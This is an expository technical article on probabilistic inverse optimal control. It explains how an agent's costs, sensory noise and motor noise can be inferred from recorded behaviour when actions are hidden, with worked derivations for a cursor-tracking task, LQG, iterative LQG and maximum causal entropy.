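# Inferring an Agent's Costs from Its Behaviour When Perception Is Noisy and Actions Are Unobserved: Probabilistic Inverse Optimal Control

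## What is being inferred, and why are the actions hidden?

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal or a machine, and its objective is expressed as a cost, such as distance from a target plus fuel burned. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer chooses the cost and computes the actions that keep it low. In the probabilistic version of the inverse problem, a researcher estimates the cost along with how well the agent perceives its surroundings and how steadily it moves, by looking for the values that make the recorded behaviour most probable.

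A person uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a dot that moves a little at random in each video frame. The cursor trails behind the dot and jitters around it. Poor eyesight could explain this, since someone who can barely see the dot has to watch for a while before being sure it has moved. An unsteady hand would explain the jitter, but not much of the lag. Or the person may dislike effort and let the cursor fall behind because quick corrections are tiring. Probably all three contribute, but the recording contains only the paths of the dot and the cursor.

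Psychologists use this tracking experiment as a quick test of vision. The usual alternative is hundreds of separate trials, each with a yes-or-no answer, which bores people and makes their data noisier. But Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, point out that researchers had attributed all the lag and jitter in tracking to eyesight, and so underestimated how well people see.

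### The tracker as a model

The *state*, written $x$, is the physical situation at a moment, here the positions of dot and cursor. The *action*, $u$, is the signal the person sends to move the hand. The *observation*, $y$, is the noisy reading of the state that the person gets through the eyes, and the *belief*, $b$, is the running estimate that the person builds out of successive observations. If $p_t$ is the position of the dot in frame $t$ and $q_t$ that of the cursor, a bare version of the task is

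$$q_{t+1} = q_t + u_t + \sigma_m \varepsilon_t, \qquad y_t = p_t + \sigma \eta_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ and $\eta_t$ are fresh random draws from a standard bell curve. The number $\sigma_m$ is the size of the *motor noise*, the random difference between the movement sent and the movement made. The number $\sigma$ is the *perceptual uncertainty*. What the person minimises is the *cost function*,

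$$\sum_t \left[ (p_t - q_t)^2 + c\, u_t^2 \right],$$

which adds the squared gap between dot and cursor to a price $c$ on effort. With $c = 0$ the person would jump straight to wherever the dot seems to be. The larger $c$ is, the more gradually the cursor closes in.

The three explanations of the sloppy cursor now correspond to three numbers: $\sigma$ for the eyesight, $\sigma_m$ for the hand, and $c$ for the reluctance. Straub and Rothkopf's fuller model has a few more, including ones for the person's uncertainty about where the cursor is and their possibly mistaken idea of how the dot moves.

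This model is a small example of a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, the standard model of sequential choice when the state is visible only through noise. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the present state and action and on nothing earlier. In general form a POMDP of this kind has

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, v_t), \qquad y_t = h(x_t, w_t), \qquad J = \mathbb{E}\Big[ c_T(x_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} c_t(x_t, u_t) \Big].$$

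The function $f$ describes how the world changes, $h$ describes the agent's senses, and $J$ is the expected cost up to the final time $T$. The noises $v_t$ and $w_t$ are standard Gaussian, but $f$ and $h$ can scale them. If $f$ multiplies $v_t$ by the size of the action, the motor noise becomes *signal-dependent*, as it is in people, whose movements vary more when the motor commands are stronger.

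A belief is a full probability distribution over possible states, given every observation so far. *Hamiltonian Potential Optimization for Partially Observed Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) restates the classical result that, under standard Markov assumptions, this distribution is a sufficient statistic for control, so an agent that keeps it can discard the individual observations without losing any information relevant to what it should do next. Most practical methods keep less than the full distribution, often only the mean of a Gaussian.

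### The agent's problem and the observer's

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) explicitly separates two problems that are easy to confuse. The agent tries to act well on noisy readings, while the observer, which may be an experimenter or a learning algorithm, tries to infer what sort of agent it is.

| Quantity | In the tracking task | For the agent | For the observer |
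|---|---|---|---|
| State $x$ | positions of dot and cursor | visible through noise | recorded |
| Observation $y$ | the momentary visual reading | available | hidden |
| Belief $b$ | where the person thinks the dot is | available | hidden |
| Action $u$ | the signal sent to the hand | chosen | hidden |
| Parameters $\theta$ | $\sigma$, $\sigma_m$, $c$ | built in | wanted |

The observer knows the state better than the agent does, because the experimenter's computer sets the dot's position. But the observer can't see what happens inside the agent between one state and the next.

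The observer infers the parameters from the recorded states using the *likelihood*, $p(x_{1:T} \mid \theta)$, which is the probability that an agent with parameters $\theta$ would have produced the recorded sequence of states $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The observer can search for the $\theta$ that maximises the likelihood, or combine the likelihood with prior expectations about $\theta$ to get a range of plausible values.

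Computing it is awkward because an observer who has only the states can't use the Markov property that helps the agent. Suppose the cursor is resting two centimetres to the left of the dot. Whether it is about to move depends on whether the person has noticed the gap, which depends on what they saw over the last several frames, not just on the present positions. For the observer, each new state therefore depends on the entire past through the person's unrecorded belief.

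The observer also assumes that the agent behaves optimally, or nearly so. "Optimal" here means optimal given the agent's own noise and dislike of effort, so even a sluggish tracker with a large $c$ qualifies. A more demanding assumption is that the observer knows the form of $f$, $h$ and the cost, and only some of their parameters are unknown. In their examples, Schultheis and colleagues treated only the costs as unknown, reasoning that movement scientists often have good models of the body and its noise, and understand the cost least. In principle, their likelihood could also be used to infer the other parameters.

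### Why nobody records the action

In a person or an animal, an action is a pattern of nerve activity or muscle activation that experimenters usually don't observe, whereas a robot's action is a number that a program computed and can store. Straub, Koeppl and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems*, give this as the first reason why most existing methods don't suit behavioural experiments.

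Even in a well-equipped laboratory, the action can be several steps removed from what is measured. In *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning*, Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) filmed people's reaching movements with ten cameras, which tracked six reflective markers on the arm and head a hundred times a second. In their model of the arm, the action is the input from motor neurons to the muscles, which sets the acceleration of the joint torques. None of the equipment measured this input. Calculating it from the film would require differentiating position twice to get the limb's acceleration, working out the torques from that, and then differentiating the torques twice more. Each differentiation magnifies the errors in the recording.

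For a mouse cursor, the calculation only requires subtracting the position in one frame from the position in the next, but by the first equation above this difference is $u_t + \sigma_m \varepsilon_t$, the action plus the motor noise. An observer who treats the difference as the action will mistake motor noise for intended movement, and so attribute the variability to erratic decisions rather than an unsteady hand.

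The problem of hidden actions rarely arises in other fields. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey methods for inferring preferences from choices, where the action is typically something like buying a car. They describe one application to 110 million Google Maps trips, in which the data are the routes people chose. The likelihoods in their survey multiply the probabilities of recorded actions in recorded states, which is reasonable when the actions can be observed.

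### Noise in the senses and noise in the recording

The phrase "noisy observations" has two meanings in this literature, and they require different mathematics. *Consistent inverse optimal control for infinite time-horizon discounted nonlinear systems* (Wang, Ringh and Zhang, 2026) uses it for the observer's measurement error. The agent sees the true state and acts on it. The observer receives the state and the action, both with random error added, and knows the distribution of that error, for example from calibrating the sensors.

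Recording error enters after the agent has acted. A shaky camera makes the recorded cursor jitter even when the real one moves smoothly, and a better camera would fix this. Noise in the agent's senses comes before the action and changes the behaviour itself. A person with blurred vision moves the cursor to the wrong place, and a better camera won't remove that error, which is part of what the observer wants to study. An observer who confuses the two will either attribute the camera's errors to the agent or discard evidence about the agent's eyesight.

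Both can be present at once. Schultheis and colleagues give the agent its observations $y_t$ and give the observer a separate recording,

$$o_t = S x_t + U \vartheta_t,$$

in which the matrix $S$ picks out the parts of the state that the equipment can register, $\vartheta_t$ is Gaussian noise, and $U$ sets its size. They needed this for a rhesus monkey reaching towards targets, because the data held only positions of the hand, while the model's state also included velocity and acceleration. In the terminology used from here on, an *observation* is always the agent's.

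Choices can also look random to an observer for reasons unrelated to noisy perception or measurement. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust review, the agent chooses deterministically, but its choices look random because it knows something about its own tastes that the observer doesn't. The tracking case is similar in that some of the apparent randomness comes from information that only the agent has.

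### From Kalman's question to the four gaps

In 1964, Kalman posed the inverse problem in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*: given a rule for turning states into actions, find every cost for which that rule is optimal. He solved it completely for the easiest setting, with linear dynamics, quadratic costs, a single control variable and a measurable state. A stable rule is optimal for some such cost if and only if a quantity called the return difference has an absolute value of at least one at every frequency. Feedback shrinks disturbances at frequencies where this value is above one and amplifies them where it is below one. Some stable controllers are therefore not optimal for any quadratic cost, which is a caution for methods that assume their subject must be optimising something.

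Kalman started from the rule itself. Computer scientists later wanted to start from examples of behaviour and to allow a wider range of problems. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell tried to recover a reward function, which is a cost with its sign reversed, from observed optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms need the agent's complete policy, its rule for acting in every state. The third works from a finite set of recorded trajectories. All three face what the paper calls degeneracy, meaning that a large set of different rewards fits the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ng and Russell therefore preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. This is a sensible heuristic, but nothing guarantees that the agent's real reward has that property.

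Researchers studying human movement faced a similar problem, because many of the things they had proposed the brain might minimise, such as jerk, torque or energy, predict nearly the same path on ordinary point-to-point reaches. Berret and colleagues therefore asked twenty people to close their eyes and touch a tall vertical bar anywhere along its height, from five starting postures, and collected 2,000 movements. Because the height was free, the candidate costs predicted visibly different reaches. To fit the costs, an inner loop computed the best movement for a given weighted mix of eight costs, and an outer loop adjusted the weights until that movement resembled the person's. The mix that best reproduced average behaviour combined the mechanical work done at the joints with the smoothness of the joint movements.

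Berret and colleagues' method is an advance on guessing one cost and checking it, but its model has no noise. They assumed that the trajectories were optimal and left out stochastic theories of movement because these did not fit their deterministic framework. Their main analysis compared simulated paths with each person's average path. A second analysis took the spread between trials into account and led to the same conclusions about the costs. It used the spread to decide how closely the model had to match each part of the movement, but did not trace the spread to the senses or the muscles.

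By 2023 many more methods were available, but Straub and colleagues identified four problems that kept most of them from being useful for behaviour like the tracker's. Most methods assume the actions are known. Most also attribute variability only to a policy that is random by design, usually under the principle of maximum causal entropy (behaviour as random as the agent's aims allow), whereas biological variability has several distinct sources in the senses and the muscles. Many fit the cost by adjusting its weights until averages such as the mean squared distance to the target agree between model and data, a procedure that does not readily extend to estimating the agent's noise or other features of its internal model. Finally, the one well-developed theory that handles all this, linear-quadratic-Gaussian control (LQG), requires linear dynamics and plain Gaussian noise, but an arm with a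 shoulder and an elbow has nonlinear dynamics and noise that grows with the signal.

According to the paper's review of prior work, earlier methods had different gaps. The 2021 method of Schultheis and colleagues did not need recorded actions and allowed signal-dependent noise, but it assumed linear dynamics. Kwon and colleagues handled nonlinear dynamics and estimated several kinds of parameter together, but they needed recorded actions. Others handled partial observability for problems with a short list of possible states and actions. In their slides for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Straub and colleagues claim the first method for systems that are continuous, partially observable, nonlinear and stochastic, with unobserved actions. A 2026 method by Wang and colleagues still assumes recorded actions, but it handles nonlinear dynamics and comes with proofs that its estimates converge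 on the true cost.

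## How does an agent act well when it sees poorly and moves imprecisely?

To judge whether a set of parameters explains a recording, the observer must first work out how an agent with those parameters would behave. This forward problem has an exact solution only under narrow conditions. Otherwise the observer needs an approximation, and some approximations leave out kinds of behaviour, such as moving to get a better view.

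### Linear dynamics and constant noise

The narrow conditions are those of *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* control, or LQG. The next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action, the cost is quadratic, and Gaussian noise of constant size enters both the movement and the senses:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + V v_t, \qquad y_t = H x_t + W w_t, \qquad J = \mathbb{E} \sum_t \left[ x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R u_t \right].$$

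The matrix $H$ determines what the agent senses, $V$ and $W$ set the size of the noise, $Q$ penalises bad states, and $R$ penalises effort. In the mouse tracker, the state is the pair of positions, $Q$ produces the squared gap between them, and $R$ is $c$.

The agent needs a rule for forming beliefs and a rule for acting on them. For the beliefs, the best rule is the filter that Kalman published in 1960, four years before he posed the inverse problem:

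$$b_{t+1} = A b_t + B u_t + K_t (y_t - H b_t).$$

The agent predicts the next state from its current belief $b_t$ and its action $u_t$, then corrects the prediction using the difference between what it saw and what it expected to see. The *filter gain* $K_t$ sets the strength of the correction. The agent chooses the action $u_t = -L_t b_t$, where $L_t$ is the *controller gain*.

Todorov (2005), in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation Methods Adapted to the Noise Characteristics*, puts the formulas for the two gains side by side. In the notation used here they are

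$$K_t = A P_t H^\top (H P_t H^\top + W W^\top)^{-1}, \qquad P_{t+1} = V V^\top + (A - K_t H) P_t A^\top,$$

$$L_t = (R + B^\top S_{t+1} B)^{-1} B^\top S_{t+1} A, \qquad S_t = Q + A^\top S_{t+1} (A - B L_t).$$

$P_t$ is the covariance of the error in the agent's belief, and it is computed forwards from the start. $S_t$ gives the cost still to come, which is $x^\top S_t x$ plus a constant for an agent in state $x$. It is computed backwards from the end, because the cost of being in a state depends on what the agent can still do about it.

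The formulas for $K_t$ don't contain the cost matrices, and the formulas for $L_t$ don't contain the noise matrices. An engineer can therefore design the best filter without knowing the goal, design the best controller as though the state were visible, and connect the two. This is the *separation principle*. Action still depends on perception, as Straub and Rothkopf note, because the controller acts on the belief. A person with blurred vision tracks less accurately because their belief is less accurate, but they turn belief into movement by the same rule as a person with sharp vision and the same dislike of effort.

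Separation works partly because the agent knows its own action. It includes $B u_t$ in its prediction, so the action cancels out of the error $x_t - b_t$ and doesn't affect how certain the agent is. Separation also depends on the cost being quadratic. When the agent is unsure of a position, the expected squared distance from the target is the squared distance between its best guess and the target, plus a variance that its actions can't change. If overshooting were much worse than undershooting, a person who saw poorly would do better to aim short, so the controller would have to account for the noise.

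### The tracker's two gains

Suppose the dot takes a random step of variance 1 in each frame, and the person reads its position with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ but sees the cursor exactly. Let $P$ be the variance of the person's error about the dot just before a new look. The filter gives the new look a weight of $K = P/(P + \sigma^2)$, so a look counts for more when the person was less certain beforehand. Afterwards the variance falls to $P\sigma^2/(P+\sigma^2)$, and then the dot steps again and adds 1. Once the two effects balance,

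$$P = \frac{P\sigma^2}{P + \sigma^2} + 1, \qquad \text{which rearranges to} \qquad P^2 - P - \sigma^2 = 0.$$

Since this makes $P + \sigma^2$ equal to $P^2$, the gain is simply $K = 1/P$.

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, $P$ is 1.618 and $K$ is 0.618. With $\sigma^2 = 4$, $P$ is 2.562 and $K$ is 0.390. If the dot suddenly jumps and then stays put, the sharper-eyed person's belief moves, on average, 94% of the way to the new position within three looks, and the other person's moves 77%. The slower response is worthwhile because, with $\sigma^2 = 4$, a single look is typically off by 2 units, while a belief that blends many looks is off by only 1.25.

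For the controller, only the gap $d = p - q$ matters. Suppose the future cost of a gap is $S d^2$ plus a constant. Moving the cursor by $u$ costs $c u^2$ and leaves a gap of $d - u$, so the person minimises $c u^2 + S(d-u)^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $u = Ld$ with $L = S/(S+c)$. Putting this back in, and adding the $d^2$ that the person pays in the present frame, gives

$$S = 1 + \frac{Sc}{S+c}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad S^2 - S - c = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad L = \frac{1}{S}.$$

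The dot's next step and the motor noise both raise the expected cost, but by an amount that doesn't depend on $u$, so neither affects $L$. The person doesn't know $d$ exactly, but by the separation principle they can use $b - q$ instead.

This is the filter's equation with $c$ in place of $\sigma^2$. The controller gain is 0.618 when the effort weight $c$ is 1 and 0.390 when it is 4. This symmetry makes the tracker a hard test for an observer trying to distinguish noisy perception from a high effort weight.

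The gains settle quickly. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a starting value of $P = 1$, the next three values are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.615. Because their tracking trials lasted about a thousand frames, Straub and Rothkopf ignored the first few frames and treated both gains as constants.

### Noise that grows with the signal

A model with constant noise describes people poorly. In experiments Todorov cites, in which people push without moving, the standard deviation of muscle force rises linearly with its mean. Similarly, visual errors in judging an object's position grow in proportion to its distance from the centre of gaze.

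The tracker shows what this does to the controller. If the motor noise is $\sigma_m u_t \varepsilon_t$ instead of $\sigma_m \varepsilon_t$, a movement of size $u$ adds $\sigma_m^2 u^2$ to the expected squared gap. The same derivation then gives

$$S^2 - (1 + \sigma_m^2) S - c = 0, \qquad L = \frac{1}{S}.$$

When $\sigma_m = 0.5$, a person who doesn't mind effort at all ($c = 0$) closes only 80% of the gap they see, because a larger movement would be too erratic. With $c = 1$, the gain falls from 0.618 to 0.554, the same as for a person with constant motor noise and $c = 1.45$. This is why *A generalized iterative LQG method for locally-optimal feedback control* (Todorov and Li, 2005) compares the effect of such noise to that of an energy cost.

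Signal-dependent noise and a penalty on effort have similar but not identical effects, which helps an observer tell them apart. In Todorov's simulations of reaching, both made the hand stop short of the target, but the effort penalty did so much more strongly. Signal-dependent noise also encourages an agent to leave errors uncorrected when they don't matter for the task. In earlier simulations that Todorov cites, increasing the effort penalty weakened this tendency.

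Assuming the wrong type of noise can reverse a prediction. Todorov simulated 10,000 ten-centimetre reaches at each of several durations between a quarter and about a third of a second. Slower reaches ended more accurately with signal-dependent noise, as they do in people, but less accurately with constant noise of the same average size.

Accounting for noise can also change which cost seems necessary. Researchers using noiseless models had needed an explicit penalty on jerky movement to reproduce the smooth rise and fall of a hand's speed. Todorov credits Harris and Wolpert with showing in 1998 that minimising the error at the end of the movement produces realistic paths, provided that motor noise grows with the control signal. The smoothness term in Berret and colleagues' noiseless fits may therefore partly reflect noise rather than how much their participants cared about smoothness.

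### Why the gains become entangled

In the tracker, signal-dependent motor noise changes $L$ but not $K$, because the person sees the cursor exactly. If the cursor is blurred, separation no longer holds, because the best filter and the best controller depend on each other. A vigorous movement leaves the person less sure where the cursor is, so the best filter gives more weight to the next observation. The best controller depends on the filter because losing track of the cursor matters less to someone who will quickly find it again.

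Todorov's equations contain both dependences. Let the matrices $C_i$ scale the motor noise with the action, and let $S^x$ and $S^e$ be the prices, at the next time step, of a bad state and of an error in the belief. Leaving out noise inside the agent's own estimate, the controller gain and the error covariance become

$$L_t = \Big(R + B^\top S^x B + \sum_i C_i^\top (S^x + S^e) C_i \Big)^{-1} B^\top S^x A,$$

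$$P_{t+1} = V V^\top + (A - K_t H) P_t A^\top + \sum_i C_i L_t M_t L_t^\top C_i^\top,$$

where $M_t$ is the average of $b_t b_t^\top$. The filter gains affect $L_t$ through $S^e$, and the controller gains affect later values of $K$ through $P$.

Todorov solves for one set of gains at a time. The procedure starts with ordinary Kalman gains and runs backwards through the movement to find the best controller for that filter. It then runs forwards to find the best filter for that controller, and repeats both passes until the expected cost stops falling. To make this possible, Todorov assumes that the agent chooses its filter gains in advance and doesn't adjust them during a movement. A better agent would adjust them, for example by trusting its eyes more after an unusually large correction, but the difference was negligible in Todorov's simulations. The procedure converged quickly in 10 models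 of published experiments and 200 randomly generated ones, and showed no sign of getting stuck in inferior solutions.

However, the derivation wrongly assumes that the agent's estimate is unbiased, meaning that whenever the agent believes the state is 5, the state is 5 on average. As Damiani, Anzai and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stochastic Optimal Control and Estimation with Multiplicative and Internal Noise*, a burst of noise can push the belief far upwards while the state hardly moves, so unusually high beliefs tend to be too high.

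The mistake matters most when there is *internal noise*, which disturbs the belief directly instead of entering through the senses. Todorov included it because a Kalman filter's uncertainty about the position of a stationary object shrinks towards zero with continued observation, whereas people who look at an object out of the corner of the eye fairly soon stop getting better at locating it. Damiani and colleagues dropped the assumption of unbiasedness and adjusted all the gains together by gradient descent on the expected cost. In a simulated reaching task in which internal noise made up a tenth of the total, this lowered the cost by up to 90%.

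This affects the inverse problem directly, because Schultheis and colleagues computed their agent's gains with Todorov's procedure, and their model has a term for internal noise. Whenever that term isn't zero, the agent they fit to behaviour isn't optimal, though it is meant to be.

The Kalman and controller gains may often interact only weakly in real tasks. *Dissociable Effects of Urgency and Evidence Accumulation during Reaching* compares simulated reaches with and without signal-dependent noise. The noise did not change the Kalman gains for the cursor's visible position, and the controller gains showed only a small interaction between sensory uncertainty and movement speed.

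### Nonlinear dynamics

For a jointed arm, no single pair of matrices $A$ and $B$ will do, because the same torque at the shoulder moves the hand differently when the elbow is bent. Close to any one posture, though, a linear approximation is reasonable. *Iterative LQG* strings together many such approximations along a planned movement. Todorov and Li's version works like this:

1. Guess a sequence of actions $\bar u_t$ and simulate the movement $\bar x_t$ that it would produce without noise. This is the *nominal trajectory*.
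2. At each time step, replace the dynamics $f$ by its tangent, with $A_t = \partial f/\partial x$ and $B_t = \partial f/\partial u$, and replace the cost by a quadratic with the same slope and curvature. The result is an LQG-like problem in the deviations $\delta x_t = x_t - \bar x_t$ and $\delta u_t = u_t - \bar u_t$.
3. Solve this problem backwards from the final step, which gives a rule of the form $\delta u_t = l_t + L_t\, \delta x_t$. The term $l_t$ improves the plan, and $L_t$ corrects departures from it.
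4. Run the new rule forwards to get a new nominal trajectory, and go back to the linearising step. Stop when the trajectory no longer changes.

The backward step can fail when a complicated cost curves downwards in some direction, because the quadratic approximation then has no minimum and the best action appears to be infinitely large. Todorov and Li remove the downward curvature and add a constant that makes the change to the plan smaller. If the new plan is worse than the old one, they increase the constant and try again.

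Even so, the method only improves the plan it starts from, so its result can depend on that plan. Li and Todorov (2007), in *Iterative linearization methods for approximately optimal control and estimation*, tested this on a simulated arm with two joints and six muscle groups, using 50 random starting guesses for each of eight reaching directions. Every run ended close to the same solution when the agent could see the state, but when it had only noisy observations, about half the runs found the best solution and the rest settled on something worse. An engineer can solve this problem by running the method a few times from different guesses and keeping the best result. For an observer, it means that "optimal" behaviour in a nonlinear model is only the best behaviour that a local search has found.

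Beliefs need a similar approximation. The *extended Kalman filter* uses the nonlinear functions to make its predictions and their tangents to calculate the gain:

$$b_{t+1} = f(b_t, u_t, 0) + K_t \big( y_t - h(b_t, 0) \big).$$

A walker might judge their position from the direction of a tower. Stepping a metre sideways changes that direction by about 27 degrees if the tower is 2 metres away, but only 3 degrees if it is 20 metres away. The same error in reading the angle therefore causes a much larger error in position when the tower is far away, so $K_t$ has to change along the route. Straub and colleagues calculate it along the nominal trajectory from iterative LQG. The belief is still a single Gaussian, so this agent can't represent uncertainty between two separate places that look alike.

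### Planning to see better

The walker can also get a better reading by walking towards the tower. *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control* (Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues, 2026) discusses this *dual effect* of control, in which an action changes both the state and what the agent will learn about it. The dual effect can also make separation fail, and whether a model agent can exploit it depends on which version of iterative LQG the observer chooses.

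Todorov and Li's version plans as though the agent will always see the state. To use it when the state is hidden, the observer adds an extended Kalman filter and substitutes the agent's belief for the state. The resulting plan ignores that the agent may see much better in some places than in others.

Li and Todorov's version calculates the filter gains before each backward pass, using the nominal trajectory and the current controller. The backward pass can then include the cost of seeing badly. Todorov's linear equations show the mechanism most clearly. If matrices $D_i$ describe how the noise in the senses grows with the state, the price of a state acquires an extra term,

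$$\sum_i D_i^\top K_t^\top S^e K_t D_i.$$

In one dimension, let $x$ be the agent's distance from a lamp, and let the noise in its observations have standard deviation $D|x|$. The noise shifts the agent's belief by $K$ times its size, and the squared error in the belief is weighted by $S^e$ in the cost. Being at distance $x$ therefore adds $D^2 K^2 S^e x^2$ to the expected cost. This gives the agent a reason to approach the lamp even though its cost function has no term for the lamp. Todorov suggests the same mechanism could predict where people look while they reach.

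The extra term has the same form as a simple preference for the lamp, so an observer will find the two hard to tell apart. Straub and colleagues simulated both versions of the agent in a task where it sees better near a light. Only the version that plans with the expected uncertainty went to the light without a built-in preference for it.

Li and Todorov's agent still has limited foresight. It plans its detour using the uncertainty it expects to have, but during the movement its actions depend only on the mean of its belief. If a gust of wind pushes it off course into the dark, it will correct its estimated position, but being less certain than planned won't make it go back for another look.

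To do this, an agent would have to plan over beliefs, treating the whole probability distribution as its state. This is the right approach in principle, but it requires a value for every possible distribution, and Bayer and colleagues describe the resulting equation as computationally intractable except in special cases. Their method approximates the belief with a set of simulated states and estimates the future cost by regression. Straub and colleagues suggest planning over beliefs for future work on the inverse problem, where the observer would have to solve the planning problem again for each new guess at the agent's parameters.

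## What does maximum causal entropy explain about variable behaviour, and what does it leave out?

The agents described so far always take the same action given the same belief at the same moment, so all the variability in their behaviour comes from their senses and muscles. Most methods for inferring costs instead make the choice of action itself random. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes *maximum causal entropy* (MCE) as the most popular formulation. An MCE agent can make any mistake, but it rarely makes mistakes that greatly increase its cost.

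### Matching averages

Suppose an observer could record a mouse tracker's actions as well as the positions of the dot and cursor. The observer calculates the average squared gap and the average squared action, which are called *features* of the behaviour. The tracker's expected cost is a weighted sum of these averages, so the observer knows that any policy with the same averages has the same expected cost, even without knowing the effort weight $c$.

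However, matching the averages doesn't settle which policy the tracker uses. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, point out that usually no optimal policy reproduces the averages of an imperfect demonstrator, while many random policies do. They choose the random policy with the highest *causal entropy*,

$$H(u_{1:T} \,\|\, x_{1:T}) = \sum_t H(u_t \mid x_{1:t}, u_{1:t-1}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(u_t \mid x_t)\Big],$$

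where $\pi_t(u \mid x)$ is the probability of action $u$ in state $x$, and the last step assumes that the policy uses only the present state. Each term measures how unpredictable the action is to someone who knows what had happened up to that moment.

Ziebart and colleagues prove that this policy gives the best predictions in the worst case, where the demonstrator's real behaviour is as hard to predict as the recorded averages allow. This gives an observer a good reason to use MCE when little else is known, but it isn't evidence that people like acting randomly.

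### Why the entropy has to be causal

Ordinary conditional entropy measures how unpredictable the actions are to someone who has seen all the states, including later ones. If a person tracking a target has no motor noise, such an observer can work out each action exactly from the cursor's next position. The actions would therefore count as fully predictable, even if the person had chosen them at random. Causal entropy avoids this by conditioning each action only on what came before it.

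The entropy of the whole trajectory causes a different problem, because it includes the randomness of the world. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent that can take a safe route to a goal worth 1, or a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. An older maximum-entropy formula weights each trajectory by the exponential of its reward, which is sound only when actions have deterministic outcomes. If the observer multiplies these weights by the outcome probabilities and ignores discounting, the safe route gets two thirds of the total probability, the successful shortcut gets one third, and the failed shortcut gets almost none. No agent can behave like this, since the shortcut fails as often as it succeeds. The shortcut's average reward is −49.5, and an MCE agent would take it about once in $10^{22}$ attempts.

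The same flaw makes predictions worse. Ziebart and colleagues simulated three agents pursuing and avoiding each other on a four-by-four grid. Across six versions of the game, MCE consistently predicted the agents' moves better than a model that let them ignore chance at a penalty.

### Soft values

The observer finds the MCE policy by giving each feature a weight and maximising the causal entropy plus the expected weighted sum of the features. The weights are Lagrange multipliers, which enforce constraints, and they act as the weights of a reward function. If we write the weighted sum as a negative cost, $-c_t(x,u)$, the MCE policy minimises expected cost minus causal entropy.

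The solution runs backwards from the end, as in ordinary optimal control. At the last action, the best compromise between low cost and high entropy makes each action's probability proportional to $\exp(-c_t)$ times the exponential of the expected final reward. Earlier actions follow the same pattern, with the future included:

$$Q_t(x,u) = -c_t(x,u) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \mid x,u\big],$$

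$$V_t(x) = \log \int \exp Q_t(x,u)\, du, \qquad \pi_t(u \mid x) = \exp\big(Q_t(x,u) - V_t(x)\big).$$

$Q_t$ is the *soft Q-function*, the value of taking an action and then following the MCE policy. $V_t$ is the *soft value* of a state, calculated backwards from $V_T(x) = -c_T(x)$ at the final time step. To calculate $V_t$, the MCE agent takes the logarithm of a sum or integral, where an ordinary agent would take the maximum of $Q_t$.

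If there are two actions, with $Q$ values of 2 and 1, an ordinary agent always takes the better one and gets 2. The MCE agent takes it 73% of the time. Its average $Q$ is 1.73, but the entropy of its choice adds 0.58, so the soft value is 2.31.

The observer then adjusts the weights until the policy's average features match the demonstrator's. Gleave and Toyer show that this is equivalent to maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions when the reward is a weighted sum of features. Maximum likelihood can also be used with other forms of reward, but the resulting policy can then no longer be justified as the most random one that matches the demonstrator's average features.

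Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on five imperfect hovering flights of a simulated helicopter, which they generated by adding noise to an optimal controller's actions. An earlier method learned a cost that led to poor flying, because no cost made the demonstrated averages optimal. The best controller for the cost learned with MCE flew at least as well as the demonstrations. But the test favoured MCE because the demonstrator's errors were random choices of action, as MCE assumes.

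### A Gaussian policy for the tracker

When the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, the integral has an exact solution. Suppose the tracker sees the gap $d$ between dot and cursor perfectly, and let $S$ again be the price of a future squared gap. Apart from terms that don't depend on the action,

$$Q(d,u) = -c u^2 - S(d-u)^2 = -(S+c)(u - Ld)^2 + \dots, \qquad L = \frac{S}{S+c}.$$

Taking the exponential gives a Gaussian centred on $Ld$, which is the action that an ordinary optimal agent would choose. If the entropy has a weight of $\tau$, known as the *temperature*, the policy is proportional to $\exp(Q/\tau)$ and its variance is

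$$\frac{\tau}{2(S+c)} = \frac{\tau L^2}{2},$$

where the second form uses the earlier result that $S + c = S^2$ and $L = 1/S$. The soft value is still quadratic in $d$ with the same coefficient $S$, since the randomness adds only a constant, so the gain doesn't change.

With $\tau = 1$ and $c = 1$, an agent facing a gap of 2 moves the cursor by 1.24 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.44. With $c = 4$, it moves by 0.78 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The agent that is more reluctant to move also varies less, because a deviation of the same size from its best movement adds more to its total cost.

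The general case has the same structure. *Maximum entropy optimal density control of discrete-time linear systems and Schrödinger bridges* describes the optimal policy (2022) as the ordinary optimal controller with independent Gaussian noise added. *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) proves the corresponding result for discounted costs. Without discounting, its covariance is

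$$\frac{\tau}{2}\,\big(R + B^\top S_{t+1} B\big)^{-1}.$$

The matrix in brackets measures how quickly the cost rises as the action moves away from the best one, so actions vary most in the directions where deviating raises the cost least. For example, suppose the tracker only has to match the dot's horizontal position. With $c = \tau = 1$, the variance is 0.19 for the horizontal action but 0.5 for the vertical action, because only the effort penalty limits vertical movement.

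People also vary more in directions that don't affect the task, but this is weak evidence for maximum causal entropy. Todorov's agents do the same without choosing actions at random, because they leave harmless errors uncorrected.

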